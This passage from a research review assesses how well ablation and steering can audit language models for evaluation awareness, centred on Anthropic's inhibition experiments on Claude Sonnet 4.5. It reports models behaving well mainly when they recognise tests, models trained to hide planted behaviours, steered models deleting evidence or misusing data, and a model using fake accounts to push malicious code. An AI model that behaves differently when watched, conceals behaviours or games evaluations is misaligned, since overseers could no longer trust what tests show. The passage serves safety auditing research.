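This makes the null result easier to interpret, because the direction can affect behaviour. But words that indicate evaluation awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's original responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The experiment doesn't show that subtracting the direction would work on a model with more evaluation awareness.

**Testing other directions.** As with the earlier mixed direction, comparing a direction only with random ones can't show whether its effect is specific to one concept. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and found that the model's evaluation awareness rose. Features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, raised it by a similar amount. A researcher who compared the scheming features only with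 random ones might have inferred a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating a direction for giving in to pressure in models where the direction passed a validation test and, as a further control, in a model where it failed. If ablating the failed direction also changed the behaviour, the ablation would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

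### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

Specificity needs a separate control, because some components matter for almost everything a model does.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five attention heads in GPT-2 that mattered most for continuing a repeated sequence of words. On new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of heads matched the chosen five.

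Ablating the chosen heads also harmed arithmetic, though. The evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat of the experiment (p = 0.27). Arithmetic wasn't an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 got every sum wrong even without ablation. The heads did pass the specificity test in a smaller relative of GPT-2.

Li and Subramani (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each with roughly 2–4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

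For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's importance and kept the top 10%. The circuit for a task consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' lists. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated all this with individual neurons in place of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and they estimated importance in two different ways. Their measure of specificity was:

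Specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The ranges in the table cover the two ways of estimating importance.

| Parts | Median share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9–4.5% | 26.8–29.4 points |

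The circuits of whole components were successful by the usual standards. They were consistent from one example to the next, and for most tasks, ablating them did more damage than ablating an equal number of random components of the same types. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In the Llama model that Li and Subramani examined most closely, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

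The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific but included only a small part of what mattered in any one example. In a preliminary test on one model, sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neurons. In one exception, removing some components that were in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit took away 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

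An auditor who calls a set of components "the refusal circuit" has to compare it with circuits for other behaviours. If ablating these components impairs refusal more than ablating random ones does, refusal depends on them, but other behaviours may depend on them too.

The study doesn't rule out specific circuits of whole components. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method made more difference than the choice of task, so some of the overlap between tasks may come from the search method. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to safety work on directions than to work on whole components.

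### Simulated brains and a microprocessor

*Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith et al., 2011) is a well-known positive control for methods that infer brain connections from scans. Smith and colleagues simulated scans under 28 sets of conditions, with every connection known, and compared how well many methods recovered the connections. Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very poorly. Partial correlation, which measures how closely the activity of two regions is related after accounting for the others, was among the best at finding which regions were connected, though it doesn't show the direction of a connection.

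In most of these simulations, a signal took about 50 milliseconds to travel between regions, but the scanner took an image only every 3 seconds. The study is therefore strong evidence against using lag-based methods on slow scans, but it provides little evidence about using them on fast electrical recordings.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that people already understood completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game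 when disabled.

Of the three games, only Donkey Kong needed these transistors, but they carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that any program can use. The lesion results were correct, because Donkey Kong did need them. It would be a mistake to infer that the transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, as a neuroscientist who found this pattern in a brain might, because a fourth game could need them too.

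Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in several regions of the chip and applied Granger causality to the averages. They recovered some of the true flow of information between regions, but this revealed little about what the chip was computing. The proportions in the lesion study probably don't carry over to language models, which usually cope much better with losing one small part. But auditors of these models still risk naming a part after the few tasks they tested.

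In *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) had more success with a simulated network that chooses between left and right. Two of its units gather evidence, two produce the movement, one inhibits others and one tracks uncertainty. Granger analysis recovered most of the connections once the researchers combined the results from correct and incorrect decisions. Most of the false links reflected indirect influences, and the missing links involved units that were not very active.

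The choice of data made a large difference. In the period after the evidence appeared, the researchers could detect the connections when the decision was very difficult and they analysed 100 milliseconds at a time, but not in easier decisions or longer stretches. Without the wiring diagram, an analyst might not have known which of these results to believe. An auditor should likewise check that the prompts make the model use the part being ablated. For example, ablating the "this is a test" direction can't reveal much if none of the prompts looks like a test.

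### Language models with a known circuit

The easiest positive control is to test the code. Huang found that an existing program meant to set one attention head's output to zero was instead zeroing a slice of the layer's output after all the heads had been mixed together. The resulting effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Huang's corrected program includes a test on a small model to confirm that an ablation changes exactly the intended numbers and that removing the ablation restores the original output.

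A harder test is to search for a circuit that somebody deliberately trained into a model, such as the one for choosing the right name in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. For several methods, the table compares how well they ranked the connections in that circuit with how well the circuits they found reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on the same task.

| Method | Finding the known circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
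|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replace each connection's value in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Quick estimate of the same effect | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| More careful estimate, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Replacing each value in turn is the closest of these methods to an ordinary ablation. It did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit, where it tended to rank the true connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately, which can miss joint effects. But the quick estimates also treat connections separately, so the second reason can't explain why those estimates did so much better.

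A method can find circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour almost perfectly and still fail to find the right connections in another. The failure here was in a single small model, so it can't show that the direct method is generally unreliable.

The benchmark's other tests concern what information a part of a model holds. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by working out whether to carry a one. If a researcher replaces that information with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the intended effect, produced the expected answer in at most 65% of such swaps in a Llama model and 35% in a Gemma model. On easy science questions, it was better at finding where the models stored the position of the right answer, scoring 84% for Llama and 88% for Gemma at the best layer.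 Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

These tests are weaker positive controls than the trained circuit, because nobody knows for certain that the models carry a one when they add. A low score could mean the method failed or that the model adds in some other way.

### Models trained to recognise tests

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a positive control for audits of evaluation awareness. They trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents claiming that it added type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. The documents also described a fictional company whose presence always meant a test. Further training strengthened the habit.

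The researchers derived a steering direction from the original model, before this training, by comparing prompts describing a test with prompts describing ordinary use. Steering the trained model towards ordinary use made it write fewer type hints, even when the prompt mentioned the company. This is encouraging because an auditor would also have to find a direction without knowing which behaviour it should change. Type hints are also easy to count, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

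One weakness is that the model had learned to treat a particular name as a sign of a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to get closer to natural evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. It had to recognise tests from ordinary cues, such as the format of a question.

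They then steered the model with a direction they built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, and how often it appeared when they simply told the model it was not being evaluated.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards ordinary use | Told that this is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
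| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering worked well where the symbol was already rare and badly where it was common. On the general-knowledge questions, the steered model still signalled that it recognised a test in 90.6% of its answers. If an auditor steered the model on these questions and found that some other behaviour stayed the same, that would be little evidence that the behaviour did not rely on evaluation awareness. Without the symbol, the auditor would have had no easy way to know that the steering had worked so badly.

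The same direction was bad at detecting recognition. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict whether the symbol would appear. On three of four sets of prompts, the direction scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. On the fourth it scored 0.93, but there the first word of the prompt was almost enough to predict the answer. A direction can therefore change a behaviour without being a good measure of the state that normally produces it. The model may have recognised some tests only while reasoning, but the probes mostly scored no better later in the reasoning.

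### Whether planted behaviours are too easy

The main objection to these positive controls is that a planted behaviour may be simpler than one that arises in ordinary training. If so, a method could pass the test and still fail in a real audit.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

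Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of its attempts on models trained with documents and the milder method, but in 22.2% on those trained with conversations and the stronger method. Tools that read or changed the models' activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. Hua et al. and Donnelly et al. both planted their behaviours with documents, so their models may be among the easier to audit.

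Steering the AuditBench models to be more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. In a real audit, where the faults aren't known in advance, an auditor might mistake such an admission for a discovery.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise from 2025 in which three of four human teams identified a planted objective. Both studies tested whether an investigator could discover a behaviour, but did not measure how often an ablation correctly identifies what the behaviour depends on. They are therefore better evidence about how hard audits are in general than about how accurate ablation is.

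Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the objection. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that developed throughout ordinary training might be spread more widely.

In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the planted behaviour also differs from the natural one in a way that matters for safety. The trained model tended to produce the symbol on prompts where the original model had remarked that it was answering a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where the original model had voiced suspicion that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). The original model voiced such suspicion on 14% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, yet the trained model produced the symbol on only 5% of those requests. The symbol is therefore a poor guide for an audit of refusals, which is mostly concerned with suspicion of this kind.

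The objection casts much more doubt on a method's success in such a test than on its failure. If steering can't suppress recognition of a general-knowledge quiz in a model that openly signals that recognition, there is little reason to trust the same steering on a model that gives no signal. A planted behaviour can, however, be harder to find than a natural one if the model has been trained to hide it. It is therefore best to test the method on several models with behaviours planted in different ways and to give the most weight to the worst result.

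An auditor can also test the method on a dependence that arose naturally and that prompts can confirm, such as a model's tendency to answer in the language of the question. A model that answers French questions in French will usually answer English questions in English. The auditor could derive a direction for French in the same way as the "this is a test" direction and check whether ablating it changes the language of the answers. Language is probably easier to find than evaluation awareness, so success would be weak evidence that the method works on evaluation awareness, but failure would be a strong reason to check the method before using it on anything harder.

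Before drawing a conclusion from an ablation, an auditor must run the whole procedure, with the same code, replacement values and readout, on negative and positive controls. The effect must be larger than those of the negative controls, which are random ablations that change the activations by the same amount and ablations chosen for unrelated behaviours. The procedure must also detect the positive controls, which are known dependences in models trained in at least two different ways, and the auditor must report its miss and false-alarm rates. If the procedure misses known dependences, a null result is not evidence that the model does not rely on the ablated part. If it often finds effects in the negative controls, a positive result is not evidence that the model does.

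## Judging a real audit: suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers inhibited directions linked to evaluation awareness and checked whether the model began to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the model's abilities and safety, describes the experiment in enough detail for an outsider to review it. As far as the company knew, this was the first time anyone had audited a leading language model's internals before its release.

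Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models on many tests of misbehaviour, but during training it also remarked more and more often that it was being tested. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after such a remark. Discarding the transcripts with such remarks would still leave any in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it. The researchers wanted to know whether this silent recognition affected the model's behaviour, and what the model would do without it.

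### Fourteen directions and a hundred honeypots

The main experiment used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, Claude plays an AI assistant that has been sharing a company's techniques with students. Emails reveal that a compliance scan could soon uncover this, and that the assistant could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log.

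To find directions to inhibit, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with a copy saved partway through training. Several of the features whose activity increased most on tests of misbehaviour were related to fake or fictional material. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase there.

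They chose 14 directions in all:

- Four were features that had grown more active during training, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Machine-generated text".
- Six were features the researchers found less systematically, for example by looking at what was active when the model remarked on a test. One has the label "Living in a simulation or dream".
- Four came from pairs of short prompts. For one of these, the researchers took the activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those on "The following is a real scenario".

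The researchers subtracted each direction at every position in the text. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and they excluded transcripts that a classifier still marked as garbled. The table shows the results for the final model.

| Test | Unmodified model remarks on a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, one direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
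|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions significantly reduced the remarks about tests. The effect on misaligned actions varied more. The rate of these actions reached 8–9% for one or more directions, but was 1–5% or zero for most. Steering the model with ten random features, as a control, reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

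### What eight changed prompts can show

The researchers ran the same prompts with and without inhibition, so the results can be compared prompt by prompt. Suppose that the most effective direction produced misaligned actions on eight of the 100 honeypots. The unmodified model misbehaved on none, so all eight changes went the same way. If inhibition made no systematic difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss:

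p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

The factor of two allows for eight changes the other way. A p-value of 0.008 would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had tested only this direction, but they tested 14, and this is the best result of the 14. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests:

14 × 0.008 ≈ 0.11

With nine changed prompts instead of eight, the corrected value is about 0.055. Neither this nor the corrected value for eight prompts is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is somewhat too strict, because several of the 14 directions have similar meanings and so are not independent tests. An auditor who had decided in advance to test only for an increase could also halve both values.

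One hundred prompts are too few to test this many directions. After correction, inhibiting a direction must change the model's behavior on ten prompts to reach a p-value of 0.05. If inhibiting it caused misaligned actions in 8% of such scenarios, a test with 100 prompts would reach ten only about 28% of the time. A test with 200 prompts would do so about 96% of the time.

The random features are also weaker evidence than they seem. If 26% of all features could cause misaligned actions at this strength, ten features chosen at random would still have a 5% chance of causing none:

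(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The experiment therefore can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that up to about a quarter of features would have an effect. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would require testing 59 random features and finding no effect from any of them.

The results are more convincing as a group. The researchers gave the ten random features the same length as the ten chosen ones, so the two groups can be compared fairly. If four of the chosen features caused at least one misaligned action and none of the random ones did, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance would be 0.04. If seven did, it would be 0.0015. But this calculation assumes the features are independent, and "Fantasy / fiction" and "Fictional / hypothetical" probably aren't. The comparison excludes the four directions from pairs of prompts because the researchers did not standardise their lengths.

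All 14 results are also compared with the same single run of the unmodified model. If the model happened to behave unusually well in that run, every direction would look harmful. This is unlikely, because the model didn't misbehave in any of the runs with random features either.

Anthropic gives the totals for each direction but no breakdown by prompt, which would help in interpreting them. If every effective direction changed the same few prompts, the experiment may have found a few borderline scenarios in which many disturbances could change the model's behavior. If different directions changed different prompts, the model's dependence on these directions would be more widespread.

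### Comparing the result with Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic stresses that the inhibited model still did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, and concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the newer model's improvement but not all of it. A simple ratio puts a number on that part:

Share of improvement lost = (rate after inhibition − rate before) / (Claude Sonnet 4's rate − rate before)

On the honeypots, the most effective direction gives 8/11, or about 73%. On the research sabotage test, two misaligned actions in 50 would give 4/40, or 10%.

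The first figure is very uncertain, because it depends on 8 and 11 cases. A rough 95% interval runs from 30% to well over 100%, so the honeypot results are compatible with evaluation awareness explaining almost all of the improvement on those prompts. The research sabotage test supports Anthropic's conclusion much better, because inhibition there brought back only a small part of a large difference.

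The comparison may also be unfair to the newer model. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with evaluation awareness inhibited to an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4, although they expect other Claude models to be sensitive to evaluation awareness too. If inhibition raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 11% to 20%, the newer model would look considerably better by comparison. To measure improvement, an auditor should inhibit evaluation awareness in both models.

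### What else the directions could represent

Anthropic can't rule out that its directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethics, but thinks this unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent ethics. This is a reasonable first check, but it relies on the features' labels. Feng and colleagues found in another model that neurons chosen for their connection with remarks about tests also contributed directly to refusals.

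The "fake or suspicious content" feature needs the closest look. When this feature is active, the model is more likely to write words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Many honeypots involve fraud or a cover-up, so inhibiting the feature might make the model less likely to notice wrongdoing within the story. The model could then misbehave more often even if recognizing the test did not affect its behavior.

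One transcript counts against this explanation. Claude had to train a model and had access to real users' data marked "Do Not Use". Unmodified Claude refused to use the data. With the feature inhibited, Claude used the data while writing that this violated the company's policy, so it had noticed the wrongdoing and gone ahead. A single transcript can't rule out the explanation, but researchers could easily check the others for the same pattern.

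Differences in stakes are a less plausible explanation. Inhibiting a "fictional" direction should make the model treat a scenario as real, and real evidence matters more than imaginary evidence. A model that was careful only when the stakes were high would then behave better, but Claude behaved worse.

A better comparison would use a feature for caution itself. On the honeypots, the feature whose activity grew second most during training was labelled "AI refusal and cautious response language". The researchers could remove any overlap with this feature from each of the 14 directions and repeat the experiment. If the misaligned actions disappeared, the original directions had probably worked at least partly by suppressing caution, although recognising a test may normally make the model cautious.

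### Strength and damage

The researchers tuned the steering strength to get a large effect. If they tuned it on the same 100 prompts, the p-values above are too low. They could have tuned the strength on one set of honeypots and measured the effect on another. They could also have tuned the strength for the random features in the same way, since random features may work best at a different strength from the chosen ones.

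Anthropic acknowledges that inhibition may have impaired the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unmodified model refused at length to delete the evidence. After the researchers inhibited a direction representing testing as opposed to conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence without discussing the decision. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic also suggests that the steered model may have begun taking every available action without much thought.

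The random features address this only in part. They show that not every disturbance of that size leads to misaligned actions, but a feature related to a scenario's content may interfere with reasoning about it more than a random one. The direction in this example also came from a pair of prompts, so it had no control vector of the same length. The researchers could test for damage by giving the inhibited model equally long office tasks without temptation. If the model also overlooked ordinary instructions, such as a request to keep a particular file, the deletions would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

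Anthropic also does not report how many transcripts were excluded, and the exclusions could change the result. If ten of the 100 transcripts were garbled and eight of the other 90 contained misaligned actions, the rate among those 90 would be 8.9%. But if all ten garbled transcripts would otherwise have contained misaligned actions, the true rate would be 18%, above Claude Sonnet 4's 11%.

The readout for the honeypots is fairly good, because it is easier to judge whether a model deleted a file than whether a long reply counts as a refusal. Remarks about tests are a less reliable sign of evaluation awareness, since a model may stop making them and still recognize a test.

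### Awareness that survives inhibition

The researchers report the effect of inhibiting each direction separately, so some evaluation awareness may have survived through backups. The 8–9% is therefore not an upper limit on how often good behaviour relied on that awareness, and inhibiting several directions together might give a higher figure.

The same problem affects the audit's comparison of the final model with the earlier snapshot, which remarked on tests less often and occasionally misbehaved even without steering. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on the snapshot, inhibiting almost any one of the directions eliminated the remarks and increased misaligned actions more than it had in the final model, in some cases to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness.

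That may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate it from another explanation. Evaluation awareness was stronger in the final model, so the same inhibition may have left more of it in place. In a made-up example, both versions misbehave in 20% of scenarios when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. Inhibition removes recognition in every scenario for the earlier version but in only 40% for the final one:

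Earlier version: 100% × 20% = 20%

Final version: 40% × 20% = 8%

The final version seems much better behaved, although the two versions would act identically if neither ever recognised a test. To tell whether the difference comes from better behaviour or from greater remaining awareness, the researchers would need to compare the versions when equal amounts of awareness remain. For example, they could steer the final model more strongly until it remarked on being tested as rarely as the earlier version. This might require enough steering to make the final model incoherent, and the question would then remain unsettled.

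The zero on the financial crimes test also has two possible explanations. The model may have had little evaluation awareness to suppress, since it remarked on a test in only 10% of those scenarios. In that case we can learn little about inhibition from the result, but it is still reassuring, because the model behaved well in scenarios that it mostly did not call tests. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the tests without saying so. Anthropic treats the result as a sign that the model is genuinely fairly well aligned, while noting that the effects of inhibition vary greatly between datasets.

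The fall in remarks is a partial positive control because it shows that inhibition affected something connected with evaluation awareness. Hua and colleagues' model with the planted type-hint habit could serve as a full positive control for the general method, but not for these directions in Claude.

### Long audits with an AI auditor

The researchers also inhibited directions during 50 automated audits, in which another AI model holds a long exchange with Claude and flags misbehaviour. To keep Claude coherent, they had to use a lower strength than on the honeypots. Inhibiting at least two directions, "Fake or suspicious content" and the one for fictional rather than real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random features.

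In one audit, Claude managed mining equipment and discovered that toxic runoff was reaching villages. The unmodified model recognised that it was being tested and declined to take part. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it kept putting production first even after learning that 47 villagers had acute poisoning. According to Anthropic, the inhibited model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. On average it was no more concerning than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, an older and larger model.

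These audits are closer to real use than a single prompt, but their scores are harder to interpret because the auditor reacts to what Claude does. If inhibition makes Claude agree to one dubious request early, the auditor may follow it with a worse one. A small effect on the first decision can become a large difference in the final score. Replaying the same conversation up to a chosen point, with and without inhibition, would measure the effect on one decision at a time.

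Across the settings, concerning behaviour tended to increase as remarks about tests decreased. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might cause both the remark and the good behaviour, or that making the remark might itself improve the behaviour. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by preventing the remark while leaving the model's internal activity alone, for instance by resampling any sentence that mentions a test. If the model still behaved well without the remark, the remark was not necessary for the good behaviour.

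### Checking the undisturbed model

Inhibition shows how an altered model behaves, so the researchers also looked for signs that the features affect ordinary behaviour. They generated ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and tested whether the four features that had grown during training could predict which responses contained misaligned actions. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model remarked on tests in too many of its responses.

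Among responses without such a remark, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. Their activity on the prompt alone was an even weaker predictor, but still better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features play some part in natural behaviour but explain only a small share of its variation.

Like a Granger analysis, this check is vulnerable to hidden common causes. An exaggerated scenario may look fake and make the wrongdoing obvious. The model might then behave well because the wrongdoing is obvious, and the "fake" feature would still predict its good behaviour. Rewriting the honeypots to vary realism and obviousness separately would help.

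The check on prompts also has an effective sample size closer to 100 than to 1,000, the number of responses, because all ten responses to a prompt follow the same text and therefore the same activations. The features can help explain why some prompts lead to more misbehaviour than others, but not why the model misbehaves in only some responses to the same prompt.

The researchers had other evidence that training had pushed the model towards recognising tests. They exaggerated the difference between two models by adjusting the score each gives to every possible next word:

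Amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Claude Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. Amplification made remarks about tests more frequent and often earlier. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no such remark but the amplified version did. Anthropic sees this as a hint that the unamplified model recognised the test without saying so. The result is good evidence about what training changed, but it doesn't show that the model's decisions relied on recognising the test.

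### Anthropic's interpretation and its rivals

Anthropic does not think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in order to deceive its testers. It thinks recognising a test may instead remind the model of its ethical principles. None of the features that grew during training seemed to concern deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that this search was far from conclusive. Two features connected with harmful AI characters became less active on the honeypots, which suggests some real improvement.

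Even if recognizing a test only reminds the model to behave well, the model may not get that reminder in ordinary use, and tests would then underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppressing this recognition can't easily show whether it acts as a reminder or gives the model a motive to impress the testers, since suppression would remove either effect.

Outside readers disagreed about how much evaluation awareness affected the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that it was probably not the main cause of the model's improvement, because the model improved on some tests that it could not have distinguished from ordinary use. He adds that awareness had some effect in many places, including some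 that Anthropic doesn't mention.

His argument usefully complements inhibition because it needs no assumptions about what a direction represents. It applies best to short requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29% of single harmful requests, compared with 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4. A real user could have typed any of those requests, but long scenarios about sabotage or fraud are much harder to make indistinguishable from real use.

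Anthropic also acknowledges that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned how to behave in this type of scenario in particular. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes more generally that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A strong effect on the honeypots and none on the financial crimes test could partly be due to the honeypots being closer to the training scenarios. The audit therefore shows only that inhibiting certain directions sometimes makes this model misbehave in scenarios like those from its training. It gives moderate support to the further claim that this happens because the model no longer recognises a test.

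### Later Claude models

Anthropic soon faced the same problem in other models. It withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October 2025, and the developer Simon Willison quotes its explanation. The tests were many variants of three extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and the model often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic expected that the model recognised the others without saying so, so it did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in reality.

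Anthropic kept the inhibition test and added other methods. Its November 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 combines the test with monitoring for remarks during training and with samples in which the model writes as a character other than its usual assistant. Its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports a separate measurement of silent evaluation awareness, which comes before the inhibition test, and a search of training transcripts for silent awareness of a grader, the program or model that scores the answers.

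Measuring silent awareness directly is a sensible addition, because an auditor can't tell from the remarks alone whether there was any awareness to suppress or how much of it remained afterwards. The measurement has to be independent of the inhibited direction. If the auditor measures awareness along that same direction and then subtracts the direction, the measurement will fall whether or not the model still recognises the test.

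Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If activity differs reliably between the two settings, auditors can take replacement values from activity recorded in real use instead of subtracting an amount chosen by hand.

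For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice or action.

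| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 8–9% from 2025. The older figure is the share of prompts on which an inhibited model took a misaligned action, while the new figures are the share of transcripts in which a judge thought awareness had shaped a choice. That choice could be harmless, such as adding a remark about the test. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

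The complaint is fair, because the score implies a causal claim that reading internal activity can't establish alone. To test that claim by inhibition, the researchers could take 200 transcripts with high scores and 200 with the lowest score, return to the moment of the choice, and rerun the model with its evaluation-awareness activity set to a value from real use. If the judge is right, the choice should change much more often in the high-scoring group. If it changes equally often in both, the 43% measures how readily the judge attributes choices to awareness, not how often the model relies on it.

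For its 5.1 models, released in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed this rating to greater uncertainty after incidents outside the laboratory, in cybersecurity tests.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Inhibiting evaluation awareness is meant to settle this kind of dispute, but it had not done so a year after the first audit.

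### METR's view of the evidence

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's wider case that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. When METR reviewed an earlier version of that report, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were, since evaluation awareness might have weakened them, and it called for a deeper investigation of the problem.

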